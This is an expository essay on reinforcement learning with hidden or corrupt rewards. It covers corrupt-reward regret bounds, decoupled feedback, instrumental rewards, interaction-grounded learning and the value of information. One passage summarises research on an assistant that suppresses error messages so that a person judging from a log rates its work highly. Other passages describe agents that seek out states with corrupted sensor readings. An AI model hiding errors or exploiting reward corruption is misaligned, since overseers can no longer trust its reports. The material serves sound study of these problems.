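The second negative result from Everitt and colleagues holds even when corruption is rare and the environment is easy. Some states may be safe, meaning that the designers have guaranteed their rewards to be accurate. At most a fixed number of the other n states, the risky ones, are corrupt, and two are enough for the proof. The agent can travel between any two states and stay wherever it likes. Good states are also common, since at least half the risky states must have a true reward of ½ or more, with similar minimums for every other reward level. This rules out a world where the only good state is impossible to recognise.

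They consider Bayesian versions of the two agents compared earlier, one that maximises the observed signal and one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. The second sounds like the cure for the robot in the shower. They prove that there are classes of worlds meeting all these conditions in which both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of

1 − 1/n

per step. True rewards in the construction run from 1/n to 1, so this is the largest regret possible.

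For example, suppose six risky states have readings of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The second agent visits them all and computes the expected true reward of each. Unless its prior is unusual, one state has the highest expected reward, say the one with reading 1, and the agent stays there. In another world, the readings are the same, but that state is truly worth 1/6 and the state with reading 1/6 is truly worth 1. Only two states are corrupt, and good states are as common as before. The agent sees the same readings as in a world where they are all correct, so it makes the same choice and gets 1/6 per step when it could have had 1.

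With 100 risky states the same swap costs 0.99 per step, though only 2% of the states are corrupt. Using the reading as evidence doesn't help, because the only evidence about a state's reward comes from that state. A false reading there never meets a contradiction. (If the agent could learn about one state's reward while standing in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, it could cross-check.)

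The theorem is about the worst world in a class, which the agent may have thought very improbable. On average over its own prior, the evidence-weighing agent does as well as any policy can, because it maximises that average. For example, a robot that knew sensors usually fail by sticking at their maximum could avoid a state that reads 1 and choose one that reads 0.99. The theorem still covers the world in which the 0.99 is the false reading, so it shows that such an agent has no guarantee, not that it usually fails.

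The result also requires a prior under which, in at least one possible world, a single state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others after the agent has seen every reading. Almost all priors meet this condition, but some very uniform ones don't, and the proof doesn't work for those. The agent that maximises the observed signal needs no such condition, since it always goes to the highest reading.

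Still, I think the worst case deserves more attention here than it usually does, because an agent that searches for high readings also tends to find sensor errors. Suppose that out of 100 states, one is truly worth 1 and two worthless ones have sensors stuck at 1. Corrupt states then make up 2% of all states but two-thirds of those that look best. Everitt and colleagues similarly point out that the agents in their examples preferred the very states that were corrupt, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random.

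Their simulations support this for agents that maximise the signal. On a small grid with four good squares, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt square that read 1 but was worth 0, a standard learning algorithm averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.01 in true reward. An agent that chose at random among the squares with high readings averaged about 0.77 in true reward, with large differences between runs. The same idea, called quantilisation, gives a worst-case bound of about 0.26 per step for 100 states with two corrupt, under the same easy conditions. The randomising agent does better because it doesn't rely on a single reading, not because it has identified the true reward any better. Part of the 0.99 must therefore come from how the Bayesian agents choose, and not from missing information alone.

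### When the ambiguity doesn't matter

An agent can also be permanently unsure about its reward and lose nothing. If the watering robot has a hose that reaches both beds at once, it earns 1 every day whichever bed is valuable. The gauge is still useless and the robot's belief in bed A stays at 0.5, but its regret is zero. Ambiguity is harmless if some behaviour is best under every hypothesis the evidence has not ruled out, and harmful otherwise.

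Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove this as an exact condition for a single decision. The unavoidable regret is zero precisely when one action is optimal in every hidden state that the history leaves possible, ignoring possibilities of probability zero. For a choice between two actions they also give its size:

D = ½ (E|δ| − |E δ|)

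where δ is the difference in cost between the two actions, which depends on the hidden state, and E is the average over the agent's belief. For the robot without its hose, δ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so D is 0.5 per day. With the prior that puts 80% on a reliable gauge, D falls towards 0.2 as readings accumulate. Ordinarily, later evidence could reduce D further, but for this robot there is none to come.

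The same distinction appears in the theory of partial monitoring, which studies repeated decisions where the feedback needn't include the reward. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives an example in which every action produces the same signal. If the first action always gives more reward, the learner needs no information and has no regret. If the second action might give more reward instead, any learner's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two cases.

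They sort all such problems with finitely many actions into four classes by worst-case regret after n rounds. Regret is zero in "trivial" games and grows roughly as √n in "easy" ones, n^(2/3) in "hard" ones and n in "hopeless" ones. In a hopeless game, each of two actions is the best choice under some hypotheses, and no combination of feedback can show which of them is better. The inverted gauge is a hopeless game, and so are monitored MDPs in which nothing the agent does will make the monitor show a reward that matters.

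With many states, hypotheses can look very different and still agree about what to do. The standard example is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If we ignore discounting, this is like adding 5 to a robot's reward whenever it enters the kitchen and subtracting 5 whenever it leaves. Along any path these changes cancel except for one term that depends on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that an expert's behaviour identifies a reward only up to changes of this kind, however much of that behaviour the learner sees. This is close enough for a learner that only needs to act well in the same environment.

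Other gaps in the evidence are harmful. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, and a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not it did so. The person's judgements therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward hypothesis can fit all the feedback while placing an enormous value on success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low value on success without suppression. This remains true even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the person's beliefs. An assistant that acted on such a hypothesis would have a reason to hide errors.

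Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the distinction into a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce in unlimited quantity, and g(R) whatever the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as a best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

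The verdict depends on the environment because g does. If its hose breaks, the watering robot must again choose a bed at even odds, because it has learned nothing from years of perfect results about which bed to choose.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old data can give the affected actions any values one likes. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, with arrival worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A hypothesis that assigns them 10 and −9 has the same average, 0.5, and many kinds of data can't separate it from the truth. In a new environment where the action leads to the first state 90% of the time, its true value is 0.1, but its value under the false hypothesis is 8.1. The result requires rewards that depend on the state the agent arrives in. If the reward depends only on the current state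 and action, it isn't averaged over arrival states, so this kind of error can't arise.

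## What assumptions make a hidden reward learnable?

The possibly inverted gauge defeated the watering robot because two explanations fitted every reading equally well: bed A with a working gauge, and bed B with a backwards one. A single case with a known answer breaks the tie. Suppose the robot takes its gauge to a neighbour's pair of beds, and the neighbour has already said which bed is the valuable one. If the gauge picks the right bed, the probability that it is reliable rises from 0.5 to

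0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The robot then goes home, where it doesn't know which bed is valuable, and the gauge reads "A". The probability that bed A is the valuable one is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Without the trip, the same reading would have left it at 0.5.

More readings at home can't raise the probability of bed A above 0.9, but more known cases raise that limit. Each correct reading at the neighbour's beds multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by 9, so after three of them the limit is 0.9986.

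Calibration works because the neighbour tells us θ for one pair of beds, so a reading there is evidence about φ alone. It assumes that the gauge works the same way in both gardens. If someone might have swapped the wires on the way home, what we learned about φ may no longer hold.

The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards implies that an agent needs some assumption linking the signal to the reward. Much work on monitored MDPs assumes that any reward the agent sees is true. Weaker assumptions can also be enough. Researchers have proved results for cases where some experiment could detect the reward, where the agent can observe the reward from several places, and where the signal depends on the situation only through the reward.

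### Rewards that an experiment could detect

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy handles unobservable rewards by defining reward as a function of instrumental states. An instrumental state is a complete set of predictions. For each action, it gives the probability of each next observation and the instrumental state that would follow that observation. Two states that lead to the same predictions count as one instrumental state, even if they have different labels in a model. The good and bad states in Kosoy's three-state example therefore merge, and no reward function on instrumental states can give them different values.

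An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state, subject to two conditions. It must be continuous, which means that predictions over some finite number of steps fix the reward to any accuracy you like. It must also be affine:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν)

Here μ and ν are instrumental states, and pμ + (1 − p)ν is the state whose predictions are the average of theirs, weighted by p and 1 − p. No experiment can distinguish this mixed state from a lottery that puts the agent in μ with probability p and in ν otherwise. If the mixed state and the lottery had different values, the reward would again depend on something unobservable.

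Kosoy proves that every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 has a matching experiment. The experiment consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually and a rule that gives the resulting history a score between −2 and 2. The expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. The score from one run can be far from that reward, but the errors average out over many runs from the same state. Conversely, any experiment of this type with bounded scores defines an instrumental reward function.

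An agent can run a suitable experiment even when the reward depends on what would happen after several different actions and it can take only one. It does this by choosing the action at random. Suppose a box has two buttons, and a light comes on with probability 0.8 after the left button is pressed and 0.4 after the right. If the reward is the average of these probabilities, it is 0.6. The agent can toss a coin to choose a button, press it, and score 1 if the light comes on and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected score is also 0.6. Kosoy's proof uses the same method at each step, with the agent choosing an action more often when the reward depends more heavily on what follows it.

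The experiment measures the reward at the moment the experiment starts, and may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines Clippy, a machine that values only paperclips, outside a closed box of scrap metal. Levers on the outside control mechanical arms inside, where mice are also causing havoc. The sounds from the box are a poor guide to what is happening inside. Clippy can open a shutter and look, but this makes the arms move chaotically and ruins whatever they have made. It has to look occasionally to learn what the levers do, but otherwise keep the shutter closed, so most of its paperclips will exist only while it can't see them.

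The robot that sorts gold and silver balls starts with the label "gold" but doesn't know how gold behaves on a scale. Its reward depends on weight, so each hypothesis about how the balls behave implies a hypothesis about the reward. When the robot learns which metal tips the scale, it also learns θ.

Kosoy also proves a bound on Bayesian regret for agents like this one, which see the state but not the reward. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a random number of steps. It then runs the reward experiment, updates its belief and draws again. If γ is the discount factor, the agent in effect plans over T = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) if the reward were visible. For a horizon of a million steps, these rates are 0.01 and 0.001,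 before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem.

A rough calculation explains the slower rate. Running N experiments takes time proportional to N and leaves an error of about 1/√N in the estimated reward, so the agent can lose about that much reward on each of T steps. The total regret, roughly N + T/√N, is smallest when N is around T^(2/3), and is then around T^(2/3) too. Regret grows at the same rate in the "hard" class of partial monitoring games, where the agent also has to give up reward to get information.

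The bound requires that the environment has no traps and that the experiment finishes in a limited time on average. It also requires the agent to know the experiment and its scoring rule from the start, which is a strong assumption. For the watering robot, a designer might specify "wait a month and count the flowers on each bed". If the only available test is the gauge that may be backwards, no valid experiment exists and the theorem doesn't apply. Kosoy leaves open how designers should turn a goal stated in their own terms into an instrumental reward function. One suggestion is to choose the simplest experiment and scoring rule that agree with the goal wherever the designers have defined it.

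### Observing one state from another

The evidence-weighing agent that Everitt and colleagues studied could have nearly the maximum regret because each state's reading was the only evidence about that state. The same agent can succeed with decoupled feedback, which means that in state s it receives a report R̂_s(s′) on a randomly chosen state s′, though the report may be blank. For example, a household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

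The crucial assumption is that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the report describes. This is plausible if water in the robot's sensors garbles everything it perceives while in the shower but nothing it perceives while in the kitchen.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, s₁ and s₂. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reward of s₁ and then that of s₂, and a dash marks a blank.

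| | Reports received in s₁ | Reports received in s₂ | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary feedback | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can infer that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other answer would make the reports in both states wrong, and at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0). This uncertainty is harmless here because s₂ is best or tied for best under all three remaining hypotheses. It becomes harmful when two states may be corrupt, because a good state and a bad one can then swap readings.

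The general theorem applies when the agent can travel between any two states and at most q of the risky states are corrupt. The agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state, it can observe that state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. One safe state is enough because its reports are always correct. Otherwise, the agent takes a majority vote. If q is 3, at least four of seven reports are correct, so the true reward wins the vote. With six reports, three matching false ones could tie with the three correct ones.

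Three gauges would therefore be enough for the watering robot if it knew that at most one was backwards. The gauges also make random errors, so the robot would first need to find each gauge's more common reading over many days and then take a majority vote.

Under the same conditions, the evidence-weighing agent's worst-case regret per step falls to zero in the long run. The proof says little about speed, though. It uses an agent that wanders at random and bounds its expected learning time by

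4 × D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, this comes to about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored deliberately should need far fewer.

Sources of feedback differ in how well they meet the condition. Everitt and colleagues suggest that stories about what people value could work well, since a story can describe any situation and an agent can hear it almost anywhere. Careful evaluations by a supervisor could also work well if the agent receives them in a laboratory the designers have made safe. Watching a person act is less reliable because it mostly gives evidence about places within a few steps of the agent.

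Another two-state example illustrates the risk. Whenever the robot lets the person act in s₂, it observes the person choosing to stay, yet half the time they both end up in s₁. The person may want to stay and succeed only half the time. Or the person may want to leave and succeed half the time, while the robot's senses are wrong in s₂. Nothing the robot can observe from s₁ helps it tell which explanation is right. If it considers faulty senses less likely, it will settle in s₂ and, if it is wrong, incur the maximum regret forever.

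Everitt and colleagues did not test decoupled feedback. The agents in their grid simulations received only ordinary rewards. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The quantilising agent's best average true reward fell from 0.77 with four good squares to 0.62 with two and 0.38 with one. An agent that chose actions at random but favoured those with higher estimated values averaged only 0.11 with four good squares. Randomising therefore works only to the extent that good states outnumber corrupt ones. Cross-checking, according to the theorem, can find even a single good state.

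The theorem handles errors of perception better than errors of judgement. If the robot's owner wrongly believes that a cleaning product is harmless, the robot will hear the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote will also be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors need different assumptions. They also assume that the agent knows where it is and that its actions can't change which states are corrupt.

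### Decoding a signal that nobody has explained

An agent can sometimes learn a hidden reward from reactions it doesn't understand, even without a trusted vantage point or an experiment with a known scoring rule. Suppose a robot waters one of ten beds, exactly one of which is valuable, and then hears either a click or a buzz. One sound means success and the other means failure, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it chooses beds at random, it succeeds about one time in ten, so the rarer sound must mean success. With two beds, both sounds would be equally common, and the robot couldn't tell them apart this way.

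Interaction-grounded learning extends this idea to feedback as complicated as a picture or a brain scan. In the original version, by Xie and colleagues, the learner sees a context x, takes an action a and receives feedback y. The hidden reward is either 0 or 1. They assume conditional independence, which means that the feedback depends only on the reward.

The learner looks for two things together, a policy π and a reward decoder ψ, which converts each piece of feedback into a rating between 0 and 1. It can't simply look for the pair with the highest average rating, because a decoder that rated everything 1 would win. Instead, it looks for the pair with the largest advantage over a policy that the designers know to be bad, such as random guessing:

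V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ) = [V(π) − V(π_bad)] × Δψ

V(π, ψ) is the average rating under policy π, and V(π) is its average true reward. Δψ is the decoder's average rating after a success minus its average rating after a failure. The learner can estimate the left side from its data, and the right side shows why maximising the left side is useful. Conditional independence ensures that the decoder makes the same mistakes whichever policy produced the feedback. If Δψ is positive, these mistakes shrink the differences between policies without changing their order, so even a poor decoder ranks the policies correctly.

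The product on the right is also positive when both factors are negative. This happens when a policy does worse than π_bad and the decoder confuses success with failure, as with the inverted gauge. For a choice among ten options with one right answer, random guessing earns 0.1. The best policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the worst policy with a perfectly backwards decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The learner picks the higher score, so it gets the sign right. The designers' knowledge that random guesses usually fail therefore settles the sign, as the neighbour's beds did. With two options, both pairs score 0.5 and the ambiguity remains.

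Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, in a setup built to satisfy conditional independence. The learner had to name the digit in each image, and its only feedback was another image, of a handwritten one if it was right or a zero if it was wrong. After 60,000 examples, it named 82.2% of digits correctly. A comparable learner that saw the reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one that was given the right answers reached 90.6%. Not being told what the feedback meant therefore lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

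In that test, a program could have sorted the feedback images into ones and zeros without looking at the contexts or actions. Xie and colleagues prove that sorting alone isn't always enough. Suppose a success produces an image of one particular digit, and a failure produces an image of any of the other nine with equal probability. Under random guessing, every digit appears 10% of the time, whichever one means success. The joint method can still find the success digit, because it is the only one that will appear every time the learner answers correctly.

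An online version has regret that provably grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds. It begins with a period of purely random actions, because with too little data the learner could settle on the backwards decoder.

### When the signal depends on the action or the person

Conditional independence often fails. Suppose a person thinks of a number, a computer displays a guess, and a scanner records the person's brain activity. The recording reflects both the number the person sees and their judgement of whether it is right. In such cases, the 2021 method can fail badly.

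*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* gives an example with ten equally common contexts, each with a different right answer. The feedback is the number of the chosen action if it was wrong, and the next number up if it was right. Always choosing correctly produces each number equally often, as random guessing does, so no decoder can show that the best policy has an advantage over random guessing. A learner that always chooses action 1 and treats the number 1 as success gets an apparent advantage of 0.8, even though it is wrong 90% of the time.

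The paper solves this by analysing each action separately. For each action, the learner trains one function to predict the reward from the context and another to decode it from the feedback. It trains the two functions to agree on real pairs of context and feedback and to disagree on shuffled pairs. If the context and feedback are related only through the reward, the reward is the only thing the two functions can agree on. The learner then uses prior knowledge that the action usually fails (or usually succeeds) under some baseline policy to determine the sign for that action.

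Across 271 classification datasets in which the feedback included the action, this method averaged 36% accuracy. The 2021 method averaged 16%, which is worse than always giving the same answer (25%). A learner that saw its rewards averaged 58%. On 83 larger datasets the new method reached 50%, so too little data probably explains part of its shortfall. In a simulation of the number-guessing task with three possible numbers, the new method was right 89% of the time with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise, while the 2021 method stayed at chance, about a third. The brain signals were simulated from real scans of people who were not thinking of a number.

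Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, kept the original independence assumption but built it into training. They train the decoder to minimise the information the feedback contains about the context and action once the decoded reward is known.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, let the feedback depend on the context, which can include who the person is, but they assume that within a given context the feedback depends on the action only through the reward.

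The learner starts by acting at random and trains a model to predict, from each reaction, which action caused it. Suppose a question has one good answer and four bad ones. A pleased reaction could only have followed the good answer, so an ideal model gives that answer a probability of 1. An annoyed reaction could have followed any of the bad ones, so each gets ¼. When the model gives a high probability to the answer the learner actually gave, the learner counts that answer as a success. This requires good actions to be scarce, so the expected rewards of the K actions must add up to less than K/2 in every context. At least one action in each context must also have a sufficiently high expected reward.

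With an ideal model, the resulting estimate never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action, so maximising the estimate gives the right policy. Zhang and colleagues replaced the sharp cut-off between "confident" and "not confident" with a gradual one, because small errors near a sharp cut-off can make a failure register as a success. They proved a T^(2/3) regret bound, the first guarantee for personalised feedback. In a digit task where the meaning of the feedback depended on the digit shown, the learner reached 90.3% accuracy with the gradual cut-off and 89.4% with the sharp one, a small difference compared with the variation of about four points between runs.

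In a test on 20,000 questions with written reactions, the method also learned to choose better answers from the text alone. A language model wrote the reactions and was instructed to sound satisfied or dissatisfied, so real people's reactions are probably harder to interpret.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* extends the approach to tasks with several steps and one hidden reward at the end. In one test, the feedback equals the reward in 70% of episodes and is its opposite in the other 30%, depending on a context that the learner can see but has to interpret. The learner reached an average reward of about 0.7, out of a possible 0.729. It could do this because only one of the five actions was good at the final step. On two-turn restaurant and cinema booking dialogues, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

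In longer tasks, the agent can reach dead ends where every action is equally good or bad. The reactions there don't vary with the action, so the learner can't infer the reward from them. The designers have to specify the value of a dead end, for example 0 for a conversation in which the assistant can only answer "I don't know". Otherwise the learner can't tell whether a dead end is better or worse than the alternatives. The paper's regret bound is also looser for longer tasks, at about T^(3/4), because the learner must first discover how to reach each final state often enough to study it.

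Feedback in ordinary language can contain more information than a reward. If a password has 20 binary digits, a learner told only "right" or "wrong" might need about a million guesses, but one told which digits are wrong needs at most two. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning from rich feedback can be exponentially faster than learning from rewards. The paper's algorithm, HELiX, has a guarantee that depends on how informative the feedback is. According to the 2026 paper on multi-step tasks, the guarantee assumes a reliable procedure for verifying the signal, so it doesn't apply to feedback whose meaning is entirely unknown.

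### Which of these assumptions can a designer check?

The easiest assumption to check is that random actions usually fail. A designer could have people grade 100 random actions. If the true success rate is 10%, there is almost no chance that 50 or more will succeed, so even a rough check will show whether most random actions fail. If a method treats contexts or actions separately, the designer would have to repeat the check for each important group of contexts or actions.

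Conditional independence means that, once the reward is fixed, the feedback does not depend on the action or the context. This is harder to check because the reward is hidden. A designer would need a sample of cases with known rewards to test whether the feedback still predicts the action or the context among the successes alone. Xie and colleagues concede that the assumption is unreasonable for raw brain recordings, in which each moment resembles the one before. They note that researchers often process such signals to remove unwanted influences before analysing them.

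For decoupled feedback, designers can count the vantage points but can't directly observe q, the limit on corrupt states. Disagreement among the vantage points gives some information about q. If seven of them split five to two over a state's reward, at least two are corrupt. If all seven agree, they may all be right or all share the same error. A safe state is easier to verify because designers can test the equipment there as thoroughly as they like.

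A designer can show that a reward is instrumental by writing down an experiment that measures it. Showing that the experiment's score matches what people care about is harder. So is showing that the environment has no traps, because the obvious way to test for a trap is to enter it.

Most of these checks use cases whose true reward someone already knows. A designer with enough of these cases could calibrate the signal directly and might not need the weaker assumptions. Interaction-grounded learning is most useful where such cases are scarce. Xie and colleagues mention locked-in patients, who may be conscious but have no other way to show what their brain signals mean. Even with these patients, a carer could ask a few questions whose answers the family knows.

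## When is it worth paying to learn about the reward?

Gathering evidence about a hidden reward usually takes time away from other work. Calibrating the gauge at the neighbour's beds takes the watering robot away from its own garden, and grading 100 random actions takes up a person's afternoon. An agent should gather such evidence only if it is likely enough to improve what the agent does next.

The value of information is the expected gain in true reward from deciding after an observation rather than before it:

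VOI = E_o[ max_a E(r | a, o) ] − max_a E(r | a)

The first term averages over everything the agent might observe, assuming it then takes the best action. The second is the most it can expect if it acts on what it already knows.

Take the robot with the 80% gauge and even odds on the two beds. Before it reads the gauge, there are four possibilities:

| | Bed A is valuable | Bed B is valuable |
|---|---|---|
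| The gauge reads "A" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The gauge reads "B" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A robot that picks a bed in advance gets the total of one column, which is 0.5 for either bed. A robot that reads the gauge first can pick the larger number in each row, which gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Reading the gauge is therefore worth 0.3 points a day.

### Free evidence

Adding up the largest number in each row never gives less than the largest column total. This is the core of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change the decision for the better. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the proof and traces the idea to unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another early version in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

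Skyrms spells out the theorem's conditions. Making the observation must not change anything that matters to the decision. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Clippy's shutter breaks it too, because looking into the box ruins the paperclips. The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. A person who expects to draw the wrong conclusion from a test, or to act perversely on the right one, may have good reason to skip it.

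The result also depends on how the agent rates its options. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one was going to do it. Skyrms describes a game in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone, leaving a visible $1,000 behind. A player who follows this theory will refuse a free look into the closed box, because the player would then take both boxes whatever was inside, and taking both would be a sign that the closed one was empty.

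Good's theorem also assumes that the agent assigns a single probability to each possibility. An agent with imprecise beliefs might instead be able to say only that its gauge is between 60% and 90% accurate. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not generalise to such agents under plausible theories of how they should choose.

For hidden rewards, the most important limit is that the expected gain depends on the agent's own beliefs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an actual gain if the observation model φ is wrong. If someone has swapped the wires on the 80% gauge and the robot is certain that nobody has, the robot expects to earn 0.8 a day by following the gauge but actually earns 0.2, which is less than it would have earned by ignoring the gauge and guessing.

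### When is one gauge better than another?

An agent that can use only one of several gauges has to compare them, and sometimes it can do so without knowing what decision it will face. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied a definition under which experiment X is more informative than experiment Y if, in every decision problem, someone with X can match any expected result achievable with Y.

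No one could check every possible decision, but Blackwell found an equivalent test, first for two hypotheses and later in general. Under this test, X is at least as informative as Y exactly when Y is a garbling of X (Tamuz, 2026, *The Value and Cost of Information*), meaning that someone who had only X's signal could produce a signal just like Y's by adding random noise.

A gauge that is right 80% of the time is at least as good for every purpose as one that is right 70% of the time. The owner of the 80% gauge can roll a die after each reading and reverse the reading on a six. The result is correct with probability 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7, so the owner can imitate the worse gauge and never needs to buy it.

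Many pairs of gauges have no such ranking. For example, one gauge might show the right bed half the time and a blank otherwise. For the robot's usual choice, this gauge gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.8 for the 80% gauge. Now suppose that watering the wrong bed kills a plant and loses 10 points, and that the robot may also leave both beds dry. With the 80% gauge, watering has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the robot does nothing and earns 0. With the gauge that is sometimes blank, it waters only when it is certain and earns 0.5 on average, so which gauge to buy depends on the penalty for mistakes.

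### The price of a reading

Suppose the robot pays c points for each reading of the 80% gauge, and can buy as many as it likes before the first of T days of watering. A purchase is worthwhile if T times the resulting increase in expected daily value is greater than its cost. The table gives the expected results for different numbers of readings, with totals for 100 days when each reading costs 1 point.

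| Readings bought | Expected daily value | Total after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 86.6 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 89.2 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 89.7 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 89.0 |

The first reading is worth buying if 0.3T is greater than c, which means that more than about 3.3c days remain. The second adds nothing, because if it agrees with the first, the robot keeps the same bed, and if it disagrees, the odds are even again and switching is no better than staying. With three readings, the robot follows the majority, which is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

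A robot that judges readings one at a time would stop after the first, however many days remained, because a second reading has no value by itself. But a second reading can be useful as a step towards a third. The robot could plan to buy a second reading, and then a third only if the first two disagree. They disagree 32% of the time, so this plan costs 1.32c on average. It raises the expected daily value by 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.096, so it is worth following when T is greater than 13.75c.

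For 100 days at 1 point per reading, the best plan is to keep taking readings until one bed leads by three. This takes 4.8 readings on average and finds the right bed 98.5% of the time. The expected total is 93.6 points, compared with 79 for the robot that stops after one reading. This plan also beats committing to seven readings in advance, because the robot stops early when the evidence is clear.

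The possibly inverted gauge shows the same problem with different kinds of evidence. A reading at home is worth nothing by itself because it leaves the odds on the beds even, and a visit to the neighbour's beds is worth nothing by itself because it gives information only about the gauge. Together they raise the expected daily value from 0.5 to 0.82, but a robot that valued each step separately would never make the visit.

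Even with a very long future ahead, the robot should take only a modest number of readings. Tamuz shows that when readings have independent errors, the chance of a wrong decision eventually falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the gauge and not on the decision. For an 80% gauge, each reading eventually cuts that chance by about a fifth. The number of readings worth taking therefore grows only with the logarithm of T/c. If the robot had a thousand times as many days ahead, it should wait for a lead about five readings larger.

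### Planning over beliefs

To find the best plan, the agent has to consider what it would believe after each possible reading, and what it would do then. If b is the probability that bed A is the valuable one, the value of having that belief is

V(b) = max{ T × max(b, 1 − b), −c + E V(b′) }

The first option is to stop and water the likelier bed for all T days. The second is to pay for a reading, move to a new belief b′ and face the same choice again. This is a small case of the earlier equation for planning with beliefs, an approach called Bayes-adaptive planning. This approach automatically values information correctly, because the plan includes everything the agent would later do with that information.

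In the garden, the belief depends only on how many readings one bed is ahead, so a computer can solve the equation instantly. Larger problems quickly become too big to solve this way. For example, if a player has six slot machines that each either pay out or don't, its belief depends on how many wins and losses it has seen on each one. Over 10,000 rounds, there are more than 10^39 possible tallies.

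In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied a version of this problem that they first presented at a workshop in 2016. At each step, the agent picks an action and decides whether to pay c to see the reward. It receives the reward either way, so its score is the total of its rewards, seen and unseen, minus what it paid. In a clinical trial, for example, a treatment may be cheap but the tests that show whether it worked may be expensive.

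Paying to see the reward always lowers the agent's net reward on that step, so agents that explore by acting on an optimistic guess never do it. For slot machines, Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to pay for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If looking isn't worthwhile in one round, it won't be in the next, because the agent will have the same beliefs and less time to use anything it learns.

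The difficulty is knowing when to stop. A single extra observation seldom changes which machine looks best, so an agent that prices observations one at a time stops too soon, like the robot after its first reading. Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that looks further ahead, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of observations in a row that it would take for the second-best machine to draw level with the best. It keeps paying as long as

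c × m < α × (expected regret from committing now)

where α is an adjustable constant. In the garden, after one "A" reading, a single "B" would bring the beds level, so m is 1, and committing to bed A has an expected regret of 0.2T. With α = 1, the robot would continue when more than 5c days remained. The exact threshold is 13.75c, so here the rule is too eager unless α is about 0.36.

In tests over 10,000 rounds, with prices of 2 and 50 per observation, the rule was never quite the best method, but its performance held up better than its rivals' when the price changed. This is to be expected, since two of the rivals ignored the price.

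### Which rewards are worth seeing?

When there are many states, an agent also has to decide which states' rewards to pay to observe. Some aren't worth paying even a little for. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't help a player choose a move. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment with a long corridor that forked at the end. Only the rewards in the last two states were worth paying to see, because the agent had to pass through all the others whatever it did.

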